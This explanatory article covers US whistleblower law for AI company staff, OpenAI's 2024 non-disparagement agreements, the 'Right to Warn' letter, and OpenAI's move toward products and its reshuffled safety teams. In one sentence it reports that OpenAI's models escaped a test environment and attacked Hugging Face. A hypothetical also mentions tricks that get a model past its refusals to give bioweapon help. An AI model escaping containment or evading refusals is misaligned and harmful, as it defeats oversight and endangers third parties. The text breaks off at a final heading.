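# Whistleblowing at AI companies: legal protection, internal loss of control, and the move from research to product engineering

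## What whistleblowing is and why it matters at AI companies

A whistleblower is a current or former insider, usually an employee but sometimes a contractor or adviser, who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. The reporting channel is the person or body that receives the report, such as a manager, the board, a regulator or a journalist. A report is a protected disclosure if the law forbids an employer to punish someone for making it. Retaliation is punishing the person anyway, by dismissal, demotion, or loss of pay or equity.

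The Institute for Law & AI's guide for lawmakers, *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, gives the core example of an employee who notices their employer breaking the law and tells the authorities. If the employer could freely fire that employee, the next one to notice a violation would probably keep quiet. Because the public has an interest in law enforcement, whistleblower laws limit employers' usual freedom to hire and fire.

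Many whistleblowers first report a problem inside their company, to a supervisor, a compliance office or an ethics hotline. The people who receive the report can often fix the problem themselves, and confidential information stays within the company. Around 2018, the National Law Review reported that about 85% of people who received whistleblower awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of investment markets, had also raised the matter internally. All of them went to the government as well, so their internal reports had not resolved the matter.

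A report to government reaches officials who can demand documents and impose penalties, and most US whistleblower laws protect such reports. Going to the press can force a response when nobody else will act, but it is riskier because the whistleblower cannot control who reads the information and few laws protect press disclosures. In 2018, Christopher Wylie told the press how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested some 50 million Facebook profiles to target political advertising, and federal inquiries followed. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019) counts Wylie among the few technology whistleblowers to risk liability for breaking a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids sharing a company's confidential information.

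### What staff can see, and why companies keep it secret

Insiders matter most when outsiders can see little of what a company does. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train AI models, test them for dangerous abilities and often use them on internal projects before the public has access. A regulator can check a chemical plant for pollution by sampling the river below it, but an unreleased model runs on the company's own computers and its test results are kept in internal documents. If an intruder gets into those computers, the security team may be the only people who know.

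In an article drafted before today's large models existed, Katyal described how the industries that design AI know more about it than the public does. Katyal was concerned about biased software in hiring, credit and criminal trials, which outsiders could not examine because it was proprietary, and proposed whistleblower protection as one way around that secrecy. The Institute for Law & AI applies similar reasoning to catastrophic dangers. It sees whistleblower law as a way for government to gather information with little burden on the industry, and would extend protection to outside testers and auditors because they are also well placed to notice new risks.

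Companies still have good reasons for secrecy. The law defines a trade secret as information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to protect. An AI company's most valuable trade secrets include its training methods and its models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without having paid to train it. The Institute for Law & AI points out that if a law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a competitor could acquire all of this by hiring away one well-placed employee. Companies would then have less reason to invest in research. Secrecy can also protect the public, because a detailed account of how a model helps with building a weapon is useful to anyone who wants to build one.

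The law backs up this secrecy. An employee who wrongfully discloses a trade secret risks a lawsuit and even criminal charges. Since 2016, however, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to anyone who discloses one in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. NDAs also restrain employees. People usually sign them with the rest of their hiring paperwork, and very few seriously consider refusing the job instead. Courts sometimes decline to enforce an NDA against a genuine whistleblower, but employees cannot know beforehand how a court will rule, so even an unenforceable NDA can keep them quiet.

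### General US law before AI-specific statutes

Private-sector whistleblowers in the United States must rely on federal statutes for particular industries and subjects, state laws of varying strength, and judge-made rules, because there is no general whistleblower statute for private-sector employees. Railway and food-processing workers each have their own federal law. AI developers do not, though a bill in Congress would give them one. Whether any of these laws helps a given employee depends on whom it protects (its personal scope) and what subjects they may report under it (its material scope).

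The law that mattered most for AI staff was California Labor Code section 1102.5, because most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the state. It covers both public and private employees. Under the text that FindLaw reproduces, the employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. The employee may report to a government or law enforcement agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, but the list does not include journalists. The section also protects employees who refuse to take part in something illegal. An employer who violates it owes the employee a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, in addition to other remedies.

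Section 1102.5 has two limits that matter a lot at an AI company. It does not apply when an employer acts against an employee for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets, and much of what AI researchers know is arguably a trade secret. The section also forbids any "rule, regulation, or policy" against reporting, but the Institute for Law & AI doubts that such wording covers an individual NDA that does not come from a wider company policy.

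Two federal statutes protect employees who report financial wrongdoing. One, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, covers employees of companies that have securities registered with the SEC or must file reports with it, and also binds those companies' contractors. It protects reports of mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, violations of SEC rules, and fraud against shareholders, whether made to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. No employment contract can waive these rights.

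The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 applies to all employers, publicly traded or not, but its section of the U.S. Code defines a whistleblower as someone who gives the SEC information about a violation of the securities laws. The Act therefore doesn't protect an employee who reports a violation only within the company, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). According to the SEC's *Whistleblower Protections* (2024), the report must also reach the agency in writing before the retaliation happens. A whistleblower who wins a retaliation claim receives double back pay, and one whose information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million receives 10 to 30% of what the government collects. An SEC rule under the Act also forbids anyone to impede reports to the agency, including through an NDA, and OpenAI's critics later relied on this rule.

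Both statutes apply to dangerous AI only through their protection of investors. An employee might use them if a company had told its shareholders that a model had passed safety tests when it had failed them.

The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects reports of danger to the public even when no law has been broken, but it covers only federal employees and applicants for federal jobs, and it excludes the FBI, the CIA and several other intelligence agencies. Under the U.S. Code, covered employees and applicants may report violations of law, gross mismanagement, gross waste of funds, abuse of authority, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The main provision protects "any disclosure" of this kind without limiting who may receive it, unless a law specifically prohibits the disclosure or an executive order requires secrecy for defence or foreign affairs. A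 scientist who tests AI models at a covered federal agency could invoke the law, but the engineers at AI companies who built the models could not.

New York applies the same test of danger to private employers. Section 740 of its Labor Law, the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, protects current and former employees and individual contractors. They may report to a supervisor or a public body anything they reasonably believe breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Before going to a public body, they must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer and allow time for a correction. They don't have to do this if, for example, the danger is imminent and serious, or they reasonably believe that a supervisor would destroy evidence or already knows and will not act. Public bodies include Congress, courts,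 regulators and the police, but not newspapers.

### A danger that breaks no law

Suppose a company's safety team finds that a new model gives extremely effective help with making a biological weapon once a few tricks get around its refusals. Managers release the model anyway, and a tester wants to warn the government. The Institute for Law & AI uses this example because the release may not break any law.

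If it violates no law, section 1102.5 does not protect the tester. California also protects complaints about unsafe working conditions, according to a staff notice at CSU Dominguez Hills, a state university, but here the danger is to the public. Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank apply only if the company also misled investors or broke securities law in some other way, and the Whistleblower Protection Act does not cover private companies. The trade-secret immunity does not apply either, because it requires a suspected violation of law. A tester in another state would often be no better protected. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), the whistleblower lawyers Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg note that general state laws may protect a report when the conduct breaks some other state law, such as one against fraud or theft. New York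 is an exception, and a tester there could bring a claim.

The Californian tester would have to rely on the common law, under which courts generally stop employers from firing people for reasons that violate a clearly established public policy. Public safety may qualify, but the outcome depends heavily on the state, the court and the facts, and the tester would have to decide whether to speak before knowing if the law would protect them.

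One objection to protecting reports of danger as such is that danger is a matter of opinion, while a court can check whether a law was broken. Under the federal Act, the test is whether a disinterested observer with the same essential facts could reasonably reach the employee's conclusion. Another possible test is whether the company broke its own safety policy, which a working group appointed by California's governor seemed to favor in a 2025 draft. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, thought this was a mistake because a strict policy would expose a company to more protected disclosures than a lax one, giving it a reason to write a weak policy. They recommended the federal wording about substantial and specific danger, which seems better. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers some reports of lawful but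 dangerous conduct, but its threshold is much higher.

### How a retaliation claim works

These laws let an employee sue or complain to an agency after a dismissal, but they do not physically prevent it. The deadline is 180 days under Sarbanes-Oxley and two years in New York, and it can be six years or more under Dodd-Frank. Broadly, the employee has to show a protected disclosure, a punishment, and a causal link between them.

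The causal link is hard to prove because an employer can usually point to some other reason. *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (Kruger, 2022), a California Supreme Court decision, gives a simple example. Wallen Lawson looked after PPG's paint in Lowe's hardware stores. By his account, a supervisor ordered him to tint slow-selling paint to shades customers had not ordered, so that Lowe's would have to sell it at a deep discount and PPG could avoid buying it back. Lawson complained twice to the company's ethics hotline and refused to take part. PPG investigated and eventually told the supervisor to stop, but left him in charge of Lawson. Some months later it fired Lawson for poor performance, and he had in fact often missed his sales targets.

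A federal trial court rejected Lawson's claim because he had too little evidence that PPG's stated reason was a pretext. The California Supreme Court held that this was the wrong test. Under Labor Code section 1102.6, the employee must show that retaliation was, more likely than not, a "contributing factor" in the decision, and may succeed even if legitimate factors also contributed. The employer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have made the same decision for legitimate, independent reasons if the employee had never blown the whistle. New York's section 740 is easier on employers because it makes other grounds for the dismissal a defence and does not require clear and convincing proof.

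Sarbanes-Oxley has the same two steps as California, but courts disagree about how much the employee must prove at the outset. Trevor Murray, a securities strategist at the bank UBS, complained of pressure to skew his research, and UBS let him go five or six months later in a round of job cuts. A jury found for Murray. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes New York, reversed, on the ground that a whistleblower must prove retaliatory intent. In February 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed: according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*, the employee must prove a contributing factor but need not prove intent. (Two years earlier the California court had read its own, very similar statute as requiring intent.)

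The Second Circuit then ruled for UBS again. The trial judge had told jurors that whistleblowing was a contributing factor if it "tended to affect" the dismissal in any way, but the appeals court held that it must actually have caused or helped to cause the dismissal. According to ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court declines to revive UBS retaliation lawsuit* (2025), Murray replied that at least ten circuits use the broader definition and that the narrower one keeps whistleblowers from relying on evidence such as close timing. On 24 November 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear his case again, so he lost the jury's verdict.

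## OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked people leaving the company to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbade them from criticising it even with information that was not confidential. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the company shares or share-like units they had already earned. Few outsiders knew this, because signatories could not mention the agreement. The journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) revealed the terms in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, published in Vox on 17 May. The two leaders of OpenAI's long-term safety team had resigned that week, and former employees were saying almost nothing about why.

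### What departing staff had to sign

OpenAI had used such agreements since at least 2017, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong that reproduces several of the clauses. In 2017 OpenAI was a nonprofit whose staff had no equity to lose, and the agreements were not linked to equity until 2019. New employees signed onboarding papers that required them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving, or OpenAI would cancel their vested units. A general release is usually a promise not to sue a former employer over past events, so a new employee who noticed this requirement had little reason to expect a lifelong ban on criticism.

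The clauses in the post required the employee to keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever" and barred them from making "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. Anyone who broke these promises became liable, without limit, for any damage OpenAI might suffer.

An ordinary NDA covers particular information. A former employee bound by one may not reveal the results of an unpublished safety test, but can call a published safety report inadequate. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a non-disparagement clause forbids the criticism itself, even if every fact behind it is public. Because the NDA already covers trade secrets, a company can drop the non-disparagement clause without exposing them.

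Non-disparagement clauses are an ordinary part of severance deals. When someone leaves on bad terms, the company may offer pay it does not owe in exchange for a promise not to disparage it, and sometimes it makes the same promise in return. US law generally lets adults sign away rights this way. At OpenAI, however, many people signed in exchange for equity they had already earned.

The threat was serious because many employees received more of their pay in equity than in salary. OpenAI was a private company, so staff could not sell their units on a stock exchange and had to wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale that the company organises. OpenAI gave at least two departing employees only seven days to sign, and when they asked for more time, it warned them that not signing could affect their equity. After another employee sought legal advice instead of signing, the company changed its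 threat and said that people who did not sign could keep their units but could not take part in future tender offers. Without those sales, they might get nothing from their equity for years.

It is hard to tell how much the non-disparagement clause itself kept people quiet. One signatory, who later worked at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, commented under the LessWrong post that fear of financial penalties had never affected their decisions. They had since received legal advice that the agreement was probably unenforceable. In their experience, researchers held back mainly because of ordinary NDAs, because a lab could make life harder for their friends and collaborators, and because they wanted to be neutral experts rather than campaigners. This is one person's account, but if it is typical, many people would stay quiet even without non-disparagement agreements.

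### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's retreat

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned two years later. He wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI describes as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. He refused to sign the exit agreement, and his refusal put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. By the time Piper's article appeared, Kokotajlo had said publicly that he had to give up this equity to leave without signing.

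After publication, OpenAI told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company thought this was a change of policy. When Piper asked about this, its spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." The next day the chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation". He apologised for it and said he had not known about it but should have.

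Documents that Vox published on 22 May made this harder to accept. According to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, Altman and other senior executives had signed papers that put former employees' equity at risk. Altman signed the incorporation documents, dated April 2023, of the company that handled the equity. Executives often sign long documents drafted by lawyers, so his signature does not prove that he had noticed the clause. But OpenAI representatives were telling departing staff that the rule applied to everyone, so the clause had not been forgotten.

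OpenAI went further that week, Quartz reported, promising to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the employee. Under the company's statement about equity, Kokotajlo would keep his units. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the company backed down because of press coverage, and that the law offered Kokotajlo little protection.

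In emails to former staff, OpenAI told some that it did not intend to enforce the agreement at all, but released others only from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation clauses. One former employee realised that they still had to keep the agreement's existence secret, so they had to ask OpenAI for permission before announcing their release. This may help explain why *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* counted only five people who had publicly reported a release, out of more than 500 who might have signed.

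OpenAI did not clearly give up its power over sales of equity. It said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. Five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) wrote to Altman on 22 July, asking OpenAI to commit to removing any provision that could penalise critics, including by excluding them from tender offers. According to NDTV, OpenAI pledged in its reply not to enforce non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual. It did not address the senators' request about tender offers, and instead repeated that it had never cancelled vested equity.

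### The complaint to the SEC

One or more anonymous whistleblowers also reported the agreements to the SEC. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, called the agreements clear violations of the Dodd-Frank Act in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (2024). His firm filed a formal complaint, and on 1 July 2024 it wrote to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, to urge an immediate investigation. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* made the letter public later that month.

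The complaint relied on Rule 21F-17, which the SEC made under Dodd-Frank. The rule, published in the eCFR as *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, forbids anyone to take "any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law. This includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to stop such communication, with an exception for some information about a lawyer's representation of a client. A company can therefore break the rule without suing anyone or cancelling any equity, so OpenAI's assurance that it had never taken back anyone's units did not answer the complaint.

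The whistleblowers' letter alleged four violations:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before they disclosed confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep the agreements secret, even though the agreements themselves contained violations.
- Staff had to waive the compensation that Congress intended for whistleblowers.

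OpenAI replied that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024). But the whistleblowers wanted the SEC to fine OpenAI for every improper agreement and make it correct its "culture of secrecy", according to *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements*, by their law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto.

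They had precedents. In 2015, in the first case of this kind, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000, according to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Rule 21F-17 Violations*. It paid even though it had agreed to fix the wording and tell employees they could speak to the government without its permission. The SEC has also applied the rule to private companies, as the corporate lawyers' association ACC notes, so OpenAI's private status was no defence. But the SEC's authority is open to challenge. After seven more companies settled, the lawyer Keith Paul Bishop questioned whether the agency had exceeded its authority in *SEC Settles More Rule 21F-17(a) Cases, But Has It Exceeded Its Authority?*, and courts don't get to decide that question when companies settle.

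The SEC does not appear to have announced any charge, penalty or settlement with OpenAI in response to the complaint about the agreements. On 1 August 2024 Senator Charles Grassley (2024) asked Altman for the revised contracts, the number of employees who had asked to disclose information to federal authorities, and details of any SEC investigation. The SEC had sent OpenAI a subpoena in December 2023, but according to ABI's *SEC Investigating Whether OpenAI Investors Were Misled*, that investigation was about what the company had told its investors.

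Even a complete victory under Rule 21F-17 would have helped only some whistleblowers, because the rule covers only communication with the SEC about possible violations of securities law. OpenAI could have complied by adding a few sentences saying that nothing in the contract prevented reports to the SEC or limited rewards for them. Former employees would have been no freer to tell a newspaper that a model was dangerous.

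### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, less than three weeks after Piper's article, thirteen current and former employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six of the OpenAI signatories were anonymous, including all four who still worked there. Kokotajlo signed by name. Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind and had previously worked at Anthropic, was the only current employee to sign by name. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

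The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak obligations to tell governments, and none to tell the public. Employees could fill the gap, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be at fault. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help enough, because many of the risks were not yet illegal. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

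1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and will not punish such criticism by hindering any vested economic benefit.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns with those bodies or with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
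4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should use it first, but until then they should remain free to go to the public.

The letter's protection of "any vested economic benefit" is broader than OpenAI's promise not to cancel equity, because it would also rule out excluding someone from a tender offer. The anonymous process must let reports reach regulators and an independent organisation as well as the board, which goes beyond a company hotline.

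Companies conceded only some of the letter's demands. OpenAI had already dropped most of its non-disparagement agreements before the letter appeared. It also had an "Integrity Line" for employees' concerns, which members of Congress asked about in August, according to the law firm Orrick (2024). Anthropic began removing non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements in June. But neither company's statements about non-disparagement gave staff any right to publish confidential information.

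Some critics wanted the signatories to say more about the dangers. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that they accused OpenAI of recklessness without offering many details. An essay from CASMI, a research centre at Northwestern University, argued more harshly that the signatories were smart people who would always find other work, so they should speak up now and accept the consequences. This is a fair challenge to former employees who could have criticised published facts, especially after OpenAI released them from non-disparagement. It is less fair to those who could support their claims only by breaking an NDA, since the letter was a complaint about that restriction. Readers still could not judge how serious the undisclosed dangers were.

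### Should employees be able to go public?

The demand that companies tolerate public disclosure of confidential information is the hardest to accept. Unlike the principle about open criticism, the principle about going public has no explicit exception for trade secrets. Under it, employees need only avoid releasing confidential information "unnecessarily".

When an employee publishes information, every competitor gets it at once without having to hire the employee. Criminals and foreign powers get it too. Nobody can take it back if the employee turns out to be wrong. At a company with thousands of staff, one person with poor judgement or a grudge can do this damage.

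A careful whistleblower can avoid much of this. In the biological-weapons example, the tester could tell a newspaper that managers had ignored the test result without revealing the prompts that got around the model's refusals. No competitor would learn how to train a better model. But some risk of misuse would remain, because malicious readers would learn which model to try. In a case like this, a confidential report to an official who can act is clearly better than a newspaper article.

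Such an official is hard to find. The Institute for Law & AI recommends a government office or hotline for AI risks, and suggests that companies would worry less about their secrets if the law protected only reports made there. An employee whose report the office ignored would then have no other protected way to report. The public would still depend on companies for news of their mistakes. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (October 2026), Nolan observed that, for now, AI labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

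The right the signatories proposed is conditional. If a company builds a trustworthy anonymous process, employees must try it first, which gives companies that want to keep their secrets a sensible incentive to build one. But the letter does not define an "adequate" process or explain when one has "failed". An employee might decide that a process had failed because the board investigated and disagreed with them. New York's section 740 is more precise because it lists the circumstances in which an employee may bypass the employer, although it does not cover reports to the press. A similar list, with a deadline for the company or regulator to respond and a duty to leave out technical details, would make the demand much easier to defend. Without these limits, a company would be agreeing in advance to disclosures whose timing and content it could not predict.

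### Other companies, and terms since 2024

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements, though employees who refused to sign had less to lose than at OpenAI. They could lose severance pay, but Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, wrote that the company had never tied the agreements to vested equity. It had included them by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, and had come to think that this conflicted with its mission. McCandlish did not deny that some of the agreements had been confidential, but said that everyone who had signed one was now free to say so. Anthropic would still honour its other obligations, such as those in mutual agreements.

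Much less is public about exit terms at other AI companies. One commenter under the LessWrong post had left OpenAI before any equity vested and had no non-disparagement agreement, but had a non-solicitation clause with Google's parent company, Alphabet. The commenter described that clause, which had an end date, as far more normal.

OpenAI does not appear to have published its current exit agreement, so outsiders mostly rely on the promises it made in 2024. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has limited contracts that would stop certain AI employees from making reports the law protects.

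Andrew Ho's departure from OpenAI in July 2026 gives some idea of how equity now affects people who leave. Ho, a researcher, left after eight months and wrote the next morning that the leading AI companies were overvalued. *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he held about $700,000 in shares that he could not legally sell until after OpenAI's stock-market listing and a further waiting period. He advised former colleagues to sell in tender offers if they were eligible. Ho evidently felt free to criticise the company's valuation in public, even though this could lower the value of his own shares. However, his criticism was about money, and he revealed no confidential safety information.

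## OpenAI's change from research laboratory to product company

When OpenAI began using non-disparagement agreements in 2017, it was a nonprofit laboratory with no products. By August 2026 it had annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of about $40 billion and was preparing to list its shares. Several former employees say that safety suffered during this change. Others found more safety work at the company than its critics had led them to expect. Engineering companies also have some practices for handling danger that research groups often lack.

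### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the organization began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to pay for larger projects, and the nonprofit kept control. ProMarket's *OpenAI abandons move to for-profit status after backlash* (2025) reports that OpenAI later planned to end that control but dropped the plan in May 2025 after a public backlash.

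In the October 2025 restructuring, the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public mission as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of it. Microsoft owns roughly 27%, and employees and other investors own the rest. The Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told TIME that the state would not oppose the plan in court and had secured concessions, including a commitment that "safety will be prioritized".

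How much this protects the mission depends on the people in charge. ProMarket noted that the managers of a public benefit corporation choose how to pursue its public goals and how to measure success. The two boards also have almost the same members. When the restructuring closed, Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, was the only Foundation director without a vote on the company's board, though OpenAI promised that a second would join him in that position within a year. OpenAI says the overlap avoids fragmented governance, but it also means that most of the directors who are supposed to supervise the company for the Foundation help to run it.

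The workforce also grew quickly. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023, when its board briefly removed Altman. It later grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people in just over a year while the engineer Calvin French-Owen worked there. When he left in 2025, he had been there longer than about 70% of his colleagues. *Reflections on OpenAI* (Willison, 2025) quotes him comparing the early company to Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. In his account, a group of scientists accidentally produced a hugely popular consumer app, and the company then set out to win governments and businesses as customers.

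Commercial pressure increased in 2026. *OpenAI内部动荡加剧*, 龙's Chinese-language summary of a Financial Times report, puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at $24 billion at the end of 2025. Revenue rose by about two-thirds in eight months, but Anthropic still overtook OpenAI. By mid-August, OpenAI had reorganised about five times that year. 智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026) says the shift from research to products and revenue was driven mainly by Fidji Simo, who joined in 2025 to run the applications business. OpenAI cut back or closed exploratory projects in video generation, hardware and science and concentrated on business customers. Simo stepped back in July for health reasons. Altman remained chief executive, but by late August his co-founder Greg Brockman was running daily operations, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

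Researchers still have some power. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that the best of them are so scarce that executives cannot easily ignore them. Employees say they helped persuade OpenAI to back a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent-auditing bill in California. Brockman also dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. But these were arguments about politics, won by people the company needed to keep. A junior tester who wants to delay a launch may have much less influence.

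### Who decides on a release

In December 2023 OpenAI adopted its first Preparedness Framework, a policy on catastrophic risks from its models. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* describes a dedicated Preparedness team, a Safety Advisory Group drawn from across the company, and limits on developing or releasing a model that depend on its level of risk.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a more detailed procedure. Before a release, staff run automated tests for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The advisory group reviews the results and judges whether the model has crossed one of two thresholds. A "High" model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A "Critical" model could open an unprecedented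 route to severe harm, so it needs safeguards during development too. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards.

The group's recommendation is not binding. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision and can do so without the group, which expressly has no power to "filibuster". The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. If the group opposed a release and the chief executive went ahead, only the board could stop it, and only if it learned of the disagreement in time.

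This version also lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the competitor's. OpenAI decides whether it has met these conditions.

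### The dissolved safety teams

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview recorded that month, Leike said the goal was to work out within four years how to align superintelligence, meaning how to get AI that is far more capable than people to do what people intend. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over the four years.

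Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received that allocation. The promise was loosely worded. It covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, a share that would shrink as the company bought more chips, and OpenAI could have argued that most of it was not due until later. That argument became much weaker in May 2024, when Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year into its planned four. OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research.

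Leike explained his resignation in a series of posts on 17 May 2024, the day Piper's article about the exit agreements appeared. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time. He said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and he thought the company should spend far more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models. He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that Leike was right that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor, later that month, but Fortune's sources support his complaint about computing power, though his judgement about the whole company's culture is harder to check.

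Two smaller teams closed later. AGI Readiness, which advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI, broke up in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, left, saying that he wanted to work more independently and publish more freely. OpenAI had created Mission Alignment in September 2024 to promote the company's mission among staff and the public. In February 2026 it moved the team's few members to other jobs and called this routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company. Neither team ran the tests used to decide whether a model is safe to release, so their closure is weaker evidence about how OpenAI handles launches than a list of closed teams may suggest.

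The changes of July 2026 directly affected that testing. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, announced his departure, and the safety teams began reporting to Mia Glaese, whose new title was VP of Research and Safety. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

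The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of the month. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) repeated the report in *OpenAI preparedness team*, then added OpenAI's denial. A spokesperson said that the team still existed, and that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In both accounts, different senior staff now handle different dangers, but the accounts differ on whether they still form a team. The former head of Preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, moved to studying the safety of AI that improves itself.

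Brockman's explanation was that more capable models need stronger safeguards, so OpenAI was integrating research, safety and security more deeply into model development. The company said something similar when it closed Superalignment, and it may be true. Safety staff who work beside the people training a model can find problems early, when they are easier to fix, but they also depend more on managers who want the model finished. 龙 reports that some insiders were uneasy, including one who described a vague dread of not being ready. This is evidence of how they felt, but people could feel that way at either a careless company or a conscientious one.

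### Shorter testing before release

GPT-4, released in March 2023, had about six months of safety testing. OpenAI's next major model, GPT-4o, was the first real trial of the Preparedness Framework. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that staff had compressed the catastrophic-risk tests into a single week to meet a May launch date, and that the company had sent invitations to the launch party before testing began. One employee said they had "basically failed at the process". OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners.

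In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers now sometimes had only days to examine a model. One source, who had tested GPT-4, said some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. The Decoder noted that OpenAI published its revised Preparedness Framework shortly after these reports. METR said publicly that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time that month, so the evidence does not come only from anonymous sources.

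OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. This is a reasonable answer for some tests, since a computer can put thousands of questions about viruses to a model overnight, and a team that spent weeks writing those questions can reuse them on the next model. But it is a poor answer for dangers that nobody has thought to test for, which people find by working with a model for a long time. The reports show that testing took less time, but not that OpenAI released a model with catastrophic abilities that a longer test would have caught.

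### What French-Owen saw

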